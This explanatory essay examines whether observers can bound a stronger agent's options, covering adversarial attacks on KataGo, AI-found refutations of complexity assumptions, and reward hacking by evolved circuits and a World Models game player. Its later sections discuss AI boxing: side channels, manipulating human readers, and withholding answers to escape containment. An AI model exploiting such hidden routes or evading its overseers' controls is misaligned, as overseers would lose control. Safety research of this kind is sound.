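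The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning that KataGo chose each move without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. But the games used scoring rules that are common in computer Go, and that KataGo had trained under, which give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points.

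Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a second, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

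The ring attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it searched ten million steps per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet human amateurs beat both adversaries. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

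KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, up to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
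| The same, up to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different network design (a vision transformer) | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After nine rounds, the defender beat nearly every attack it had trained against, and the separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But in 2024 none of the three defences held up against new attacks, even though most of these were variants of the same ring, which people can easily teach a novice to avoid.

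The gift attack shows how little having the rules can help. KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one in return, but it can't because that would break the superko rule. The network had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks every move that the rule forbids.

These results also don't fit a single ranking of players by strength, because amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. The adversary won by exploiting how one particular program responds, rather than by looking further ahead, since giving it more than 600 steps of search per move didn't help. When the opponent is fixed, its responses are part of what follows from each action, so the adversary's domain was "Go against this version of KataGo", and in that domain it was the stronger agent. Someone who lists only what a better all-round player might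 do can therefore miss a route that a much worse player will find.

### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Go players rely heavily on judgment, so we might expect fewer surprises in fields where people rely on proof. The 3-SAT problem is one of the most studied in computer science. Its input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition joins up to three statements about them with "or", as in "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The question is whether some assignment of values meets every condition. The rules are fully known and checking a proposed assignment is easy, but *n* variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments.

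The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Researchers already had algorithms faster than trying every assignment, so *c* had to be well below 1.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations within about a day of each other. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. Apart from a much smaller factor, the new algorithm takes 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps. Dividing the exponent by *n*, the number of variables, leaves log log *n* / √log *n*. This ratio tends to zero as *n* grows, so the algorithm eventually takes fewer steps than 2^(*cn*) for every positive *c*. But the ratio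 falls very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, it is 1 for 65,536 variables, about 0.31 for 2^1024 variables and about 0.06 for 2^65,536.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also solves the harder problem of counting the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, in an output of 14 million tokens (roughly, word fragments). Both results are proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

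Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that Anthropic's method converts the formula into a network of *K* nodes in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of the strings it shares. To count the solutions, you multiply the matching entries from all the tables for each possible choice of strings, then add up the products. Doing this directly takes exponential time.

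The algorithm rewrites the sum as a combination of positive and negative terms, each of which is quick to compute if you take its nodes in the right order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra level squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent, measured per bit, by about 1/√2. After *t* levels, log *K* has grown by a factor of 2^*t*, while the exponent has shrunk by the square root of that factor, 2^(*t*/2). This produces the √log *n* in the running time.

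Researchers who believed ETH thought no algorithm this fast existed, so the new algorithm was a route they had not listed. Human experts had failed for decades to find it, but they could recognise and follow it within weeks of seeing it. Two computer scientists posted simpler versions of the proof within days. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who describe it as elementary and self-contained. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves.

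The refutation makes no practical difference to anyone solving 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, which no computer could store. Majdoddin improved Anthropic's algorithm but estimated that even the improved version would need about 2^(8.6 billion) variables to beat the best existing methods on general 3-SAT. Theorists can no longer assume ETH, but engineers who rely on medium-sized formulas being hard to solve are unaffected.

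### Proved bounds and believed ones

ETH was a claim about every possible algorithm, so a proof would have established a bound, but nobody had one. Fortnow explained in a 2018 Computational Complexity post that this kind of proof is difficult because showing that a problem is hard means ruling out infinitely many algorithms, whereas one algorithm is enough to show that it is easy.

Researchers believed ETH mainly because they had failed to find better algorithms. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, wrote that after more than 50 years of effort, the best algorithms for problems like 3-SAT barely improved on brute force. He thought it reasonable to conjecture that the problems really are that hard. Fortnow (2016), in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* on the blog Computational Complexity, wrote that we can't be completely sure of assumptions such as the strong form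 of ETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

Gasarch published his two-year-old private notes on why he believed ETH and two similar assumptions in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One of the two concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A known method takes about *n*² steps, and most researchers believed that no method could lower the exponent. The other was the same belief about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of *n* points, where a known method takes about *n*³ steps.

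He noted that many people had tried and failed to do better, but he did not consider this mathematical evidence. He wished he had something like the theorem that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in the large class NP. That theorem was part of his reason for believing the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that no such fast algorithm exists. By November 2026, all three assumptions had been shown to be false. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths.

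A safeguard against stronger agents depends on what a different kind of searcher will find. Decades of failure are much weaker evidence about that than about the routes human researchers tend to find.

Some such beliefs still have value. An OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, another widely used hardness assumption, so Gasarch scored himself one out of four. Fortnow pointed out in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given, and that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling whether P = NP. Barak (2012) had argued in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* that a field can also be too sceptical if it discards all evidence short of proof. Researchers can reasonably use a believed bound to plan their work, but a safeguard that fails completely if the bound is false needs stronger support.

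ETH's failure also affected results that depended on it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of published lower bounds based on ETH at hundreds if not thousands. Each has the form "if ETH holds, this problem needs at least so much time". The problems may still be hard, but these statements, though still true, no longer give any reason to think so.

Brunner and colleagues show that many of the results still hold, in slightly weaker form, under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. This hypothesis rules out an exponent of *n*^0.99, for example, but allows the new algorithms, whose exponents grow almost as fast as *n*. Nobody has proved it either, and the paper discusses weaker replacements in case it fails too.

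A proved bound may also apply only to some methods. Majdoddin proved, using a simplified measure of computing resources, that no algorithm in a family that includes Anthropic's can beat the best existing methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The proof does not cover algorithms outside that family.

### What known rules guarantee

Knowing the rules sometimes makes it possible to prove a limit that holds for every agent. The 15-puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles and one empty space in a 4 × 4 frame, and a move slides a neighbouring tile into the space. There are 16!, or about 2.09 × 10¹³, ways to arrange the tiles and the space. A short proof shows that half of these arrangements cannot be reached from the solved position.

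If the squares of the frame are coloured like a chessboard, each move takes the empty space to a square of the other colour, because it swaps the space with a neighbouring tile. An arrangement is even if an even number of swaps turns it into the solved one, and odd otherwise, so each move also changes even to odd or odd to even. When the space returns to its home corner, the number of moves from the solved position must be even, and so must the arrangement. Exchanging only tiles 14 and 15 gives an odd arrangement with the space at home, so no sequence of moves can produce it.

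The other half, about 1.05 × 10¹³ arrangements, can all be reached. The puzzle-maker Sam Loyd offered $1,000 to anyone who could swap the 14 and the 15, which no sequence of slides can do. A similar proof works for a frame of any size. Both proofs assume the solver only slides the tiles and doesn't prise them out.

Yudkowsky's example of a bound from natural science is that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The argument again depends on something that no permitted action changes, in this case the number of protons in an atom's nucleus. Lead has 82 and gold has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the nuclei, so no sequence of reactions, however long, can remove the three extra protons.

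This bound is only as certain as the physical law it relies on, and it covers only chemistry. Physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from lead in particle accelerators, so anyone who needs to prevent lead from being turned into gold also has to consider accelerators.

Alchemists failed to make gold for centuries before anyone knew about nuclei. Their failures were evidence that chemical methods could not make gold, the same kind of evidence as the failures that supported ETH, and in the alchemists' case the conclusion was right. Chemists now have a much better reason to believe it, because they know why every chemical method must fail.

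### When no general procedure exists

For some systems, no one could work out every consequence of the rules, even with unlimited time. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program *H* could do this, we could write a program *D* that reads another program's text, uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite of what *H* predicts. When *D* is given its own text, it stops exactly when *H* predicts that it won't. So *H* is wrong about *D*, and no such *H* can exist.

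This can happen even with simple rules. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on an endless grid is either alive or dead. The only rules are that a live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. But people can build patterns that work as a general-purpose computer, so a method for deciding whether any given pattern will eventually die out would also solve Turing's problem.

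Standard mathematics can't settle the behaviour of even some single machines. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes one that his student Adam Yedidia constructed in 2016. It is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, with 7,918 internal states. It runs forever when started on a blank tape, assuming that a certain strong extension of set theory is consistent. But if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they can't prove that it runs forever.

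The idea goes back to Kurt Gödel. A program could search through everything that follows from the axioms and stop if it found a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops, but proving this from the axioms would also prove their own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. Yedidia and Aaronson estimated that coding this search directly would take millions of states, so they used a more compact statement from the logician Harvey Friedman. Others have since reduced the number of states to below 1,000.

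These undecidability results matter less for safeguards than they might seem to, because they assume no limit on time or memory. You can find out whether a machine stops within a million steps by running it for that long. Even without a general method, people can settle many individual cases. The limits apply to every program, so a stronger agent has no general method either, although it may settle particular cases that the observer can't. In practice, an observer will usually run out of time long before undecidability becomes the obstacle.

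### When some rules are unknown

In all of these examples, the observer could read the rules, but nobody can do that for human psychology, which Yudkowsky gives as an example of a domain where we should expect strong uncontainability. He notes that it seems very complicated, many of its pathways are unknown, and the ways people have found to exploit it have often been surprising. When some of the laws are unknown, more computing time is not enough, because the observer doesn't have a complete set of rules to compute from.

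Unknown rules don't always make a domain rich, however. Suppose a lock has a thousand possible codes and you don't know which one opens it. You can still list every code someone could try on the keypad, and nobody needs more than a thousand attempts to open it that way. You can also know some limits on what people can do without fully understanding psychology. A guard who has never learned the combination of a safe can't be talked into revealing it, however persuasive the visitor is.

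Not knowing a law is different from leaving part of the system out of the model. Suppose an observer's model of a building contains a guard, a visitor and everything they might say to each other. If the observer doesn't know which words would persuade the guard to open a door, the model is missing a law. If the guard also has a phone that the observer forgot to include, part of the system is missing too. Perfect knowledge of how guards respond to visitors would supply the law, but the model would still leave out the phone.

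The remedies also differ. Experiments with guards and visitors could reveal more about persuasion, but they would not reveal the phone unless someone happened to use it. To find the phone, the observer has to compare the model with the actual building. An observer who knows that the guard's reactions are unpredictable can take precautions without understanding them, such as keeping visitors away from the guard, but an observer who has forgotten the phone has no reason to take precautions against it.

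## Whether actions reach causes that the model leaves out

The guard's forgotten phone suggests another criterion: a domain is rich if the agent's actions reach causes that the observer's model leaves out.

To define this exactly, suppose the observer describes each situation by a state *s* and predicts the next state from *s* and the agent's action *a*. The real system also contains variables *h* that the observer omitted. It changes as follows, with some randomness added to each line:

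- *s*′ = *F*(*s*, *h*, *a*)
- *h*′ = *G*(*s*, *h*, *a*)

The system has an unmodelled layer if *F* depends on *h* and *G* depends on *a*. This means that the real next state depends on something absent from the model, and the agent's actions affect that thing. The weather at an outdoor chess match doesn't qualify because the players can't affect the wind, even though a gust can knock over the pieces.

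An unmodelled layer gives the agent a usable route only if three conditions hold:

1. Influence: the agent's actions change the hidden variable.
2. Learning: the agent can find out, by trial or by reasoning, which actions change it and how.
3. Return: the change comes back to something on which the agent is scored.

A visitor can use the phone to get past the guard if ringing it makes the guard leave the desk (influence), if the visitor has seen this happen or can guess that it would (learning), and if the door is then unguarded (return).

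Yudkowsky's example of a useless interaction, in Arbital's draft on real-world domains, is the gravitational pull on the Moon of a pebble thrown on Earth. A 50-gram pebble accelerates the Moon at about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ metres per second squared, and moving the pebble ten metres closer increases this by about one part in twenty million. The thrower influences the Moon but could never detect the effect and gains nothing from it.

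### The evolved radio

The best-known physical example comes from hardware evolution, in which a genetic algorithm designs electronic circuits. The algorithm generates random settings for a reconfigurable circuit, scores each one on the physical device, and combines and slightly alters the better settings to make the next generation. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's use of this method to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate.

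An ordinary oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell wanted a 25-kilohertz oscillator without capacitors. He gave the algorithm ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

In preliminary trials he rewarded only oscillation. This failed because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the algorithm had nothing to improve. He then gave credit for a strong output even if it was only noise. The equipment took 20 readings of each circuit, 100 microseconds apart, so each score depended on two milliseconds of output.

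Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits were producing a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers rather than oscillating. The radio signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

To pick up a radio signal, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. These circuits used the metal tracks of the printed circuit board as an aerial and connected them to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The circuits were so sensitive that the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to them.

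The circuits had no effect on the radio waves, which the computers would have emitted anyway. The switch settings did affect one hidden variable, the voltage that the waves produced at the transistors. The algorithm had no theory of radio, but it could learn by trial which settings scored better, and the voltage affected the score because it fed into the output. All three conditions held, and the result was an unlisted route that was also reward hacking.

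A circuit diagram would not have revealed the route, because it would not have included the computers across the room. Even the genuine oscillators were hard to explain. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 percent. The circuits also did not oscillate in simulation, even when the experimenters included all the stray capacitance they expected to find, so anyone who had used that simulation to review the designs would have rejected ones that worked.

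In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used the instrument as a path to ground. A simulation of these circuits worked once it represented the oscilloscope as a resistor, so the simulator's laws had been adequate and only an object had been missing.

Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the experimenters reloaded the same settings, these circuits worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the experimenters set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuits needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge.

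They knew of only one earlier device that had built a new sensor for itself in this way. In 1958, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where electric current made iron threads grow between them. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which allowed more growth. He trained one dish in about half a day to tell a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. The threads were sensitive to vibration, although nobody had designed them as a microphone.

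Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't in practice produce a new sensor, because the programmer has to specify beforehand which parts of the surroundings affect the circuit. That is true of a simulator that works as intended, but agents can exploit a simulator's mistakes, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did with errors in their simulated physics.

### Unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit

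In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson reported evolving a circuit that depended on effects missing from its logical description. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

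The task would have been easy with a clock or a capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither and limited the circuit to 100 cells. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. The circuit therefore had to measure periods about 100,000 times longer than its cells' response time, which many people thought was impossible.

The algorithm bred 50 circuits at a time for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

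Thompson then worked out which cells the circuit was using. Only about half of the cells had any path of wires to the output. He fixed cells at constant values and kept each change that left the performance intact, until only the 32 cells that the circuit needed remained unfixed. Some of these had no path to the output. Fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit, although its output signal was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

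The argument that a cell with no path to the output can't affect it is a valid proof about the chip's logical description, but its conclusion is false for the physical chip. Like the proof about the 15-puzzle, the argument covers only routes within the model.

Thompson encoded each circuit in 1,800 bits, which gives about 10⁵⁴² possible settings. The size of that space doesn't explain this surprise, because an observer who could have examined every setting using the logical description of the chip would still have been wrong about what some of them do.

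Solutions that work through causes the model leaves out may be fragile. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the roughly 10°C range it was exposed to during evolution, but it began to make errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. This fragility should reassure an observer only a little, because another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance in the new position.

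### Cheating in a learned game

An unmodelled layer can also consist entirely of software. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used 10,000 games of random play to train a neural network to imitate a scenario from the video game *Doom*, then trained a player inside the imitation. In the scenario, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the scenario.

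In early experiments, the player found a way of moving that sometimes stopped the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the player could move so that it vanished. Neither trick works in the real game.

Describing the training environment as "the game" leaves out the network's internal state. The player's moves changed that state, which determined whether a fireball appeared and so affected the score. Learning was unusually easy because the player could read the internal state directly, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to the game engine's memory.

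They addressed this by making the network's predictions more random. A trick that depends on precise control of the internal state is less reliable when the next state is partly random. The table shows average scores for players trained at different levels of randomness.

| Randomness setting | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
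| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random scores about 210 in the real game, so the players trained with little randomness had learned nothing useful. However, the first row is weak evidence of cheating, because the monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the player did, so it didn't need to find a trick. Scores also varied widely from game to game, with a spread of 556 points either way around the best average of 1,092.

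People can make the same kind of mistake when they test current AI systems, because a test environment may turn out to be connected to the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which its model's actions reached real websites.

### "Almost all real-world domains are rich"

Yudkowsky argues that almost all real-world problems occupy rich domains, or could for all we know, because most real things are entangled with many others. As an example, he lists ways to win a real game of chess. A player could choose a move that is especially likely to fool this opponent, annoy the opponent, or try to cause a memory error. The player could also bribe the opponent with candy or an offer to lose future games. Other options are to drug or shoot the opponent, switch the pieces, pay the referees, or sabotage the cameras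 so that the opponent appears to have cheated.

The list continues with a machine that makes its own circuits act as a radio, breaks into a wireless network and builds a smarter agent on the Internet. The last item is achieving the purpose of winning "via some entirely different path".

The list illustrates the gap between logical and real chess, but Yudkowsky wrote these routes down himself, so they aren't examples of routes he failed to list. Most are crimes or tricks that any tournament official could name. The last item refers to routes nobody has thought of, but it is too vague to count as an entry.

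The radio item is the most interesting because something similar has happened. But Layzell's circuits only received a signal, and an algorithm had thousands of scored attempts to find the right settings. To break into a network, a machine would have to transmit a controlled signal and follow the network's protocol. The evolved radio shows that ordinary circuits can make radio contact with the outside world, but it is far from showing that a machine could break into a network this way.

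Because "almost all" is vague, Arbital also gives an operational version. We should assign a probability of at least 1/3 to the claim that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable, whenever its options are more complicated than those of a certain very restricted machine, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. (One stored copy of the page has lost the fraction bar and gives the probability as 13.)

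This claim differs from the original in that it concerns agents instead of domains. A probability of 1/3 is also compatible with thinking that such an agent is probably containable. Yudkowsky doesn't derive the number. The claim is best read as advice to be cautious, since even a 1/3 chance that the list of routes is incomplete would be too high for a safeguard that depends on the list.

### From interaction to use

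The thesis depends on the inference that, because everything interacts, an agent can use everything. The interactions are real, but three obstacles can stop an agent from using them.

Noise is the most familiar obstacle to detecting an effect. If an agent averages repeated trials, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. An effect a thousandth as large as the noise therefore takes about a million trials to detect, and one a millionth as large takes about a trillion. Thompson's experiment ran about 250,000 tests. Even if it had used all of them on a single question, it could not have detected an effect much smaller than 1/500 of the noise.

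An agent with more trials or better instruments can detect smaller effects, so noise alone doesn't set an absolute limit. But detecting the pebble's pull on the Moon would take more trials or better instruments than any agent we can describe could have.

Chaotic systems magnify small disturbances, so an agent's small actions can have large effects, but the agent can't choose those effects without knowing what else is disturbing the system. Suppose a disturbance to the weather doubled every day. After 40 days it would be about a trillion times larger, so a puff of air now could decide whether a storm arrived then. To know which puff would bring the storm, the agent would also need to know about every other disturbance of that size.

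An agent can control a chaotic system better if it can keep measuring and correcting. Engineers have steadied chaotic lasers and electronic circuits this way, with small, well-timed adjustments. The observer in the weather example is therefore protected by the agent's ignorance and the long gap between action and result, which a better-informed agent might reduce.

Limits on learning can also keep an agent from using a layer that is strong and close at hand. Thompson's early experiments failed because he scored each circuit only on whether its output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. The chip had the same physical effects, but the algorithm got no credit for small improvements, so it never found those effects. Layzell's first scoring rule failed for the same reason.

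A genetic algorithm learns a hidden effect only by producing it by chance and measuring the result. An agent that understands physics could work out from a textbook that a metal track can act as an aerial, and might then need few trials or none. Influence and return depend mainly on how the system is built and scored, but learning depends heavily on the agent. So when many weak agents fail to use a layer, that is little evidence that a stronger one couldn't.

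### If every physical system has such layers

One objection is that every physical system has layers that its model leaves out, so the criterion can't distinguish one physical system from another. No one has a complete model of a pencil, let alone a computer. Only formal games would count as narrow, and they would do so by definition.

The criterion does fail in this way as a yes-or-no test, and a theorem about learned models shows something similar. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a pair of models exploitable if they rank two strategies in opposite orders. If one model describes reality correctly, an agent that plans with the other may choose the worse strategy.

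The paper proves that this almost always happens. If the agent can choose any strategy that assigns fixed probabilities to actions in each state, then any two models are exploitable unless they rank every pair of strategies the same way or one of them rates all strategies as equally good. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal strategies does not prevent exploitation.

The graded version of the result is more useful. Let each time step give a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions for any state and action, measured as the greatest amount by which the probability of any set of next states can be off. Finally, let ε be the size of disagreement that the designer will tolerate. No pair of strategies exists on which the two models disagree by more than ε in both directions, provided that the agent's effective planning horizon is at most

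*H* = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps ahead for which rewards still matter much. If ε is 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, so a model with errors of at most 1 percent is safe to a horizon of 11 steps, and one with errors of at most 0.01 percent is safe to 101. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

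This can compare systems that all have imperfect models, but it has a serious limitation for an observer who has forgotten something. Because δ is the largest error anywhere, a single neglected situation can bring it close to 1 even if the model is excellent everywhere else, and the observer can't calculate δ without knowing about that situation. The theorem also assumes that both models have the same finite set of states, whereas an unmodelled layer consists of variables that one of them lacks.

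A more practical answer to the objection is that people build many systems so that small physical differences don't affect the outcome. A logic gate turns a slightly low voltage back into a full 1, so minor disturbances don't accumulate. Similarly, a player in a paper game of tic-tac-toe can press harder with the pencil or draw a crooked cross, and both players will still read it as a cross. Few of the paper's physical details affect the result of the game.

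Thompson explains that human designers keep electronics manageable by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts interact. They add a clock, for example, so that the exact timing of each part doesn't matter. He left out these restrictions so that evolution could use the whole physical behaviour of the chip. His result is therefore good evidence that the hidden layer exists, but weaker evidence about circuits that engineers have designed to suppress it.

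We can then ask how large a physical change must be to affect the score, and whether the agent can produce one that large. The answers distinguish a game on paper from a game on an unshielded circuit board, though both have layers that the model leaves out. Adding a human opponent makes such a difference because a few words can change what a person does, so very small physical changes can affect the score through the opponent.

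### Empowerment

Information theory provides a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat the agent's actions as messages and its later sensor readings as what comes out at the other end of a communication channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

𝔈 = max *I*(*A*; *S*), taken over all ways of choosing the actions.

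Here *A* is a sequence of actions, *S* is the sensor reading afterwards, and *I*(*A*; *S*) is their mutual information, the average number of bits of information about the actions in the reading. Empowerment is zero if the agent's choices make no difference to what it senses.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that, in a world without chance, an agent's empowerment reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor readings it can bring about. Suppose an agent on a large open grid can stay put or step in any of four directions. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences of actions, but these lead to only 61 different squares. If the agent senses only its position, its empowerment over five steps is therefore log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. Counting sequences of actions instead would give about 11.6 bits.

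A move in tic-tac-toe played on paper carries at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, because the player has at most nine squares to choose from. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives the general limit for *T* actions as *T* log₂ |*A*|, where |*A*| is the number of actions available each time. For the first player's five moves, this is about 15.8 bits. But the board fills up, leaving nine, seven, five, three and one squares to choose from, so the true maximum is log₂ 945, or about 9.9 bits.

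A computer that plays the game can do more than choose a square. If it can delay its move by any of 1,000 distinguishable amounts, it has 9,000 combinations of square and delay, so a single move can carry about 13.1 bits. The delay carries about three times as much information as the choice of square. The computer may also affect its surroundings through its power consumption, heat and radio emissions. If it has a network connection, it may be able to send a billion bits per second.

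No one can calculate the total capacity with confidence, because that requires knowing how likely each later state is after each action, and so requires a model that includes the hidden layer. Measuring the known channels gives only a lower limit. The formula *T* log₂ |*A*| gives an upper limit, but only if |*A*| counts everything the machine can physically do. An observer who enters 9 for tic-tac-toe has assumed that the machine can do nothing except choose a square, which is the point in question.

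Even so, the measure is useful for comparing what different agents can do with the same system. Suppose pressing a button turns a lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. An agent that doesn't know whether the lamp is on, and thinks both states equally likely, has zero empowerment over it, because the lamp ends up on half the time whether or not the agent presses the button. An agent that can see the lamp before choosing whether to press has one bit of empowerment. Salge and colleagues give the general result that knowing more about the state of the world never lowers average empowerment and can raise it.

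Feedback can help too. The original definition of empowerment covers agents that fix all their actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) builds on Philippe Capdepuy's later version, which also covers agents that respond to what they observe as they go.

Empowerment corresponds well to influence and partly to learning, because it counts only effects the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that you can make a certain neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive any result of the firing, directly or indirectly, you will never know you have this control, and it adds nothing to your empowerment.

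Empowerment does not cover return, because it counts bits regardless of what they can be used for. A program that controls every pixel on a screen in an empty room has enormous empowerment if it can see the screen, but it may be unable to reach any goal outside the room. A program that controls one switch has at most one bit of empowerment per use, but the switch may open a prison. The *Goal Revelation* paper treats empowerment as potential influence and measures the power to reach goals separately.

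We could measure the capacity from the agent's actions to its score instead of to its sensors. That would exclude the pixels when they don't affect the score. But it still wouldn't measure how important a single bit can be, and for a safeguard the relevant endpoint is often a harm that the score doesn't include.

### The provability oracle

The machine that Yudkowsky used as the boundary in his operational claim comes from a thought experiment about making a domain as narrow as possible. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the thought experiment as an unfinished dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for the AI to do more.

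Alice first proposes putting the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with only a radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on electrons in the machine's transistors. Alice concedes that the AI has some influence, but she adds three layers of simulation and says it could not learn how anything it controls affects the radio waves. Bob replies that the AI could manipulate the people who read its answers, and might learn a lot about the world by studying its own code.

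Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and controls their timing. But if the AI uses one of those bits to tell people which of two policies is better, it can still steer the future in a harmful direction. She ends with an AI that may only offer proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. The proofs use Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A separate checker outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work.

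The oracle's safety depends partly on how few bits it outputs, but more on what the bit means, since advice about a policy can also take one bit. If the checker is sound, the AI can't make it approve a proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms, so the AI can only provide a valid proof or fail to. Nobody reads the proof, so nothing else the AI might have written into it gets out. The AI could still withhold some proofs on purpose, and a reader commented on the page that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble that way.

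These protections, like any other bound, depend on the checker's output being the AI's only way to affect the outside world. The computer running the AI would still consume power and emit heat. Alice's design makes it hard for the AI to learn how to use those effects and leaves little for them to act on, but it can't remove them.

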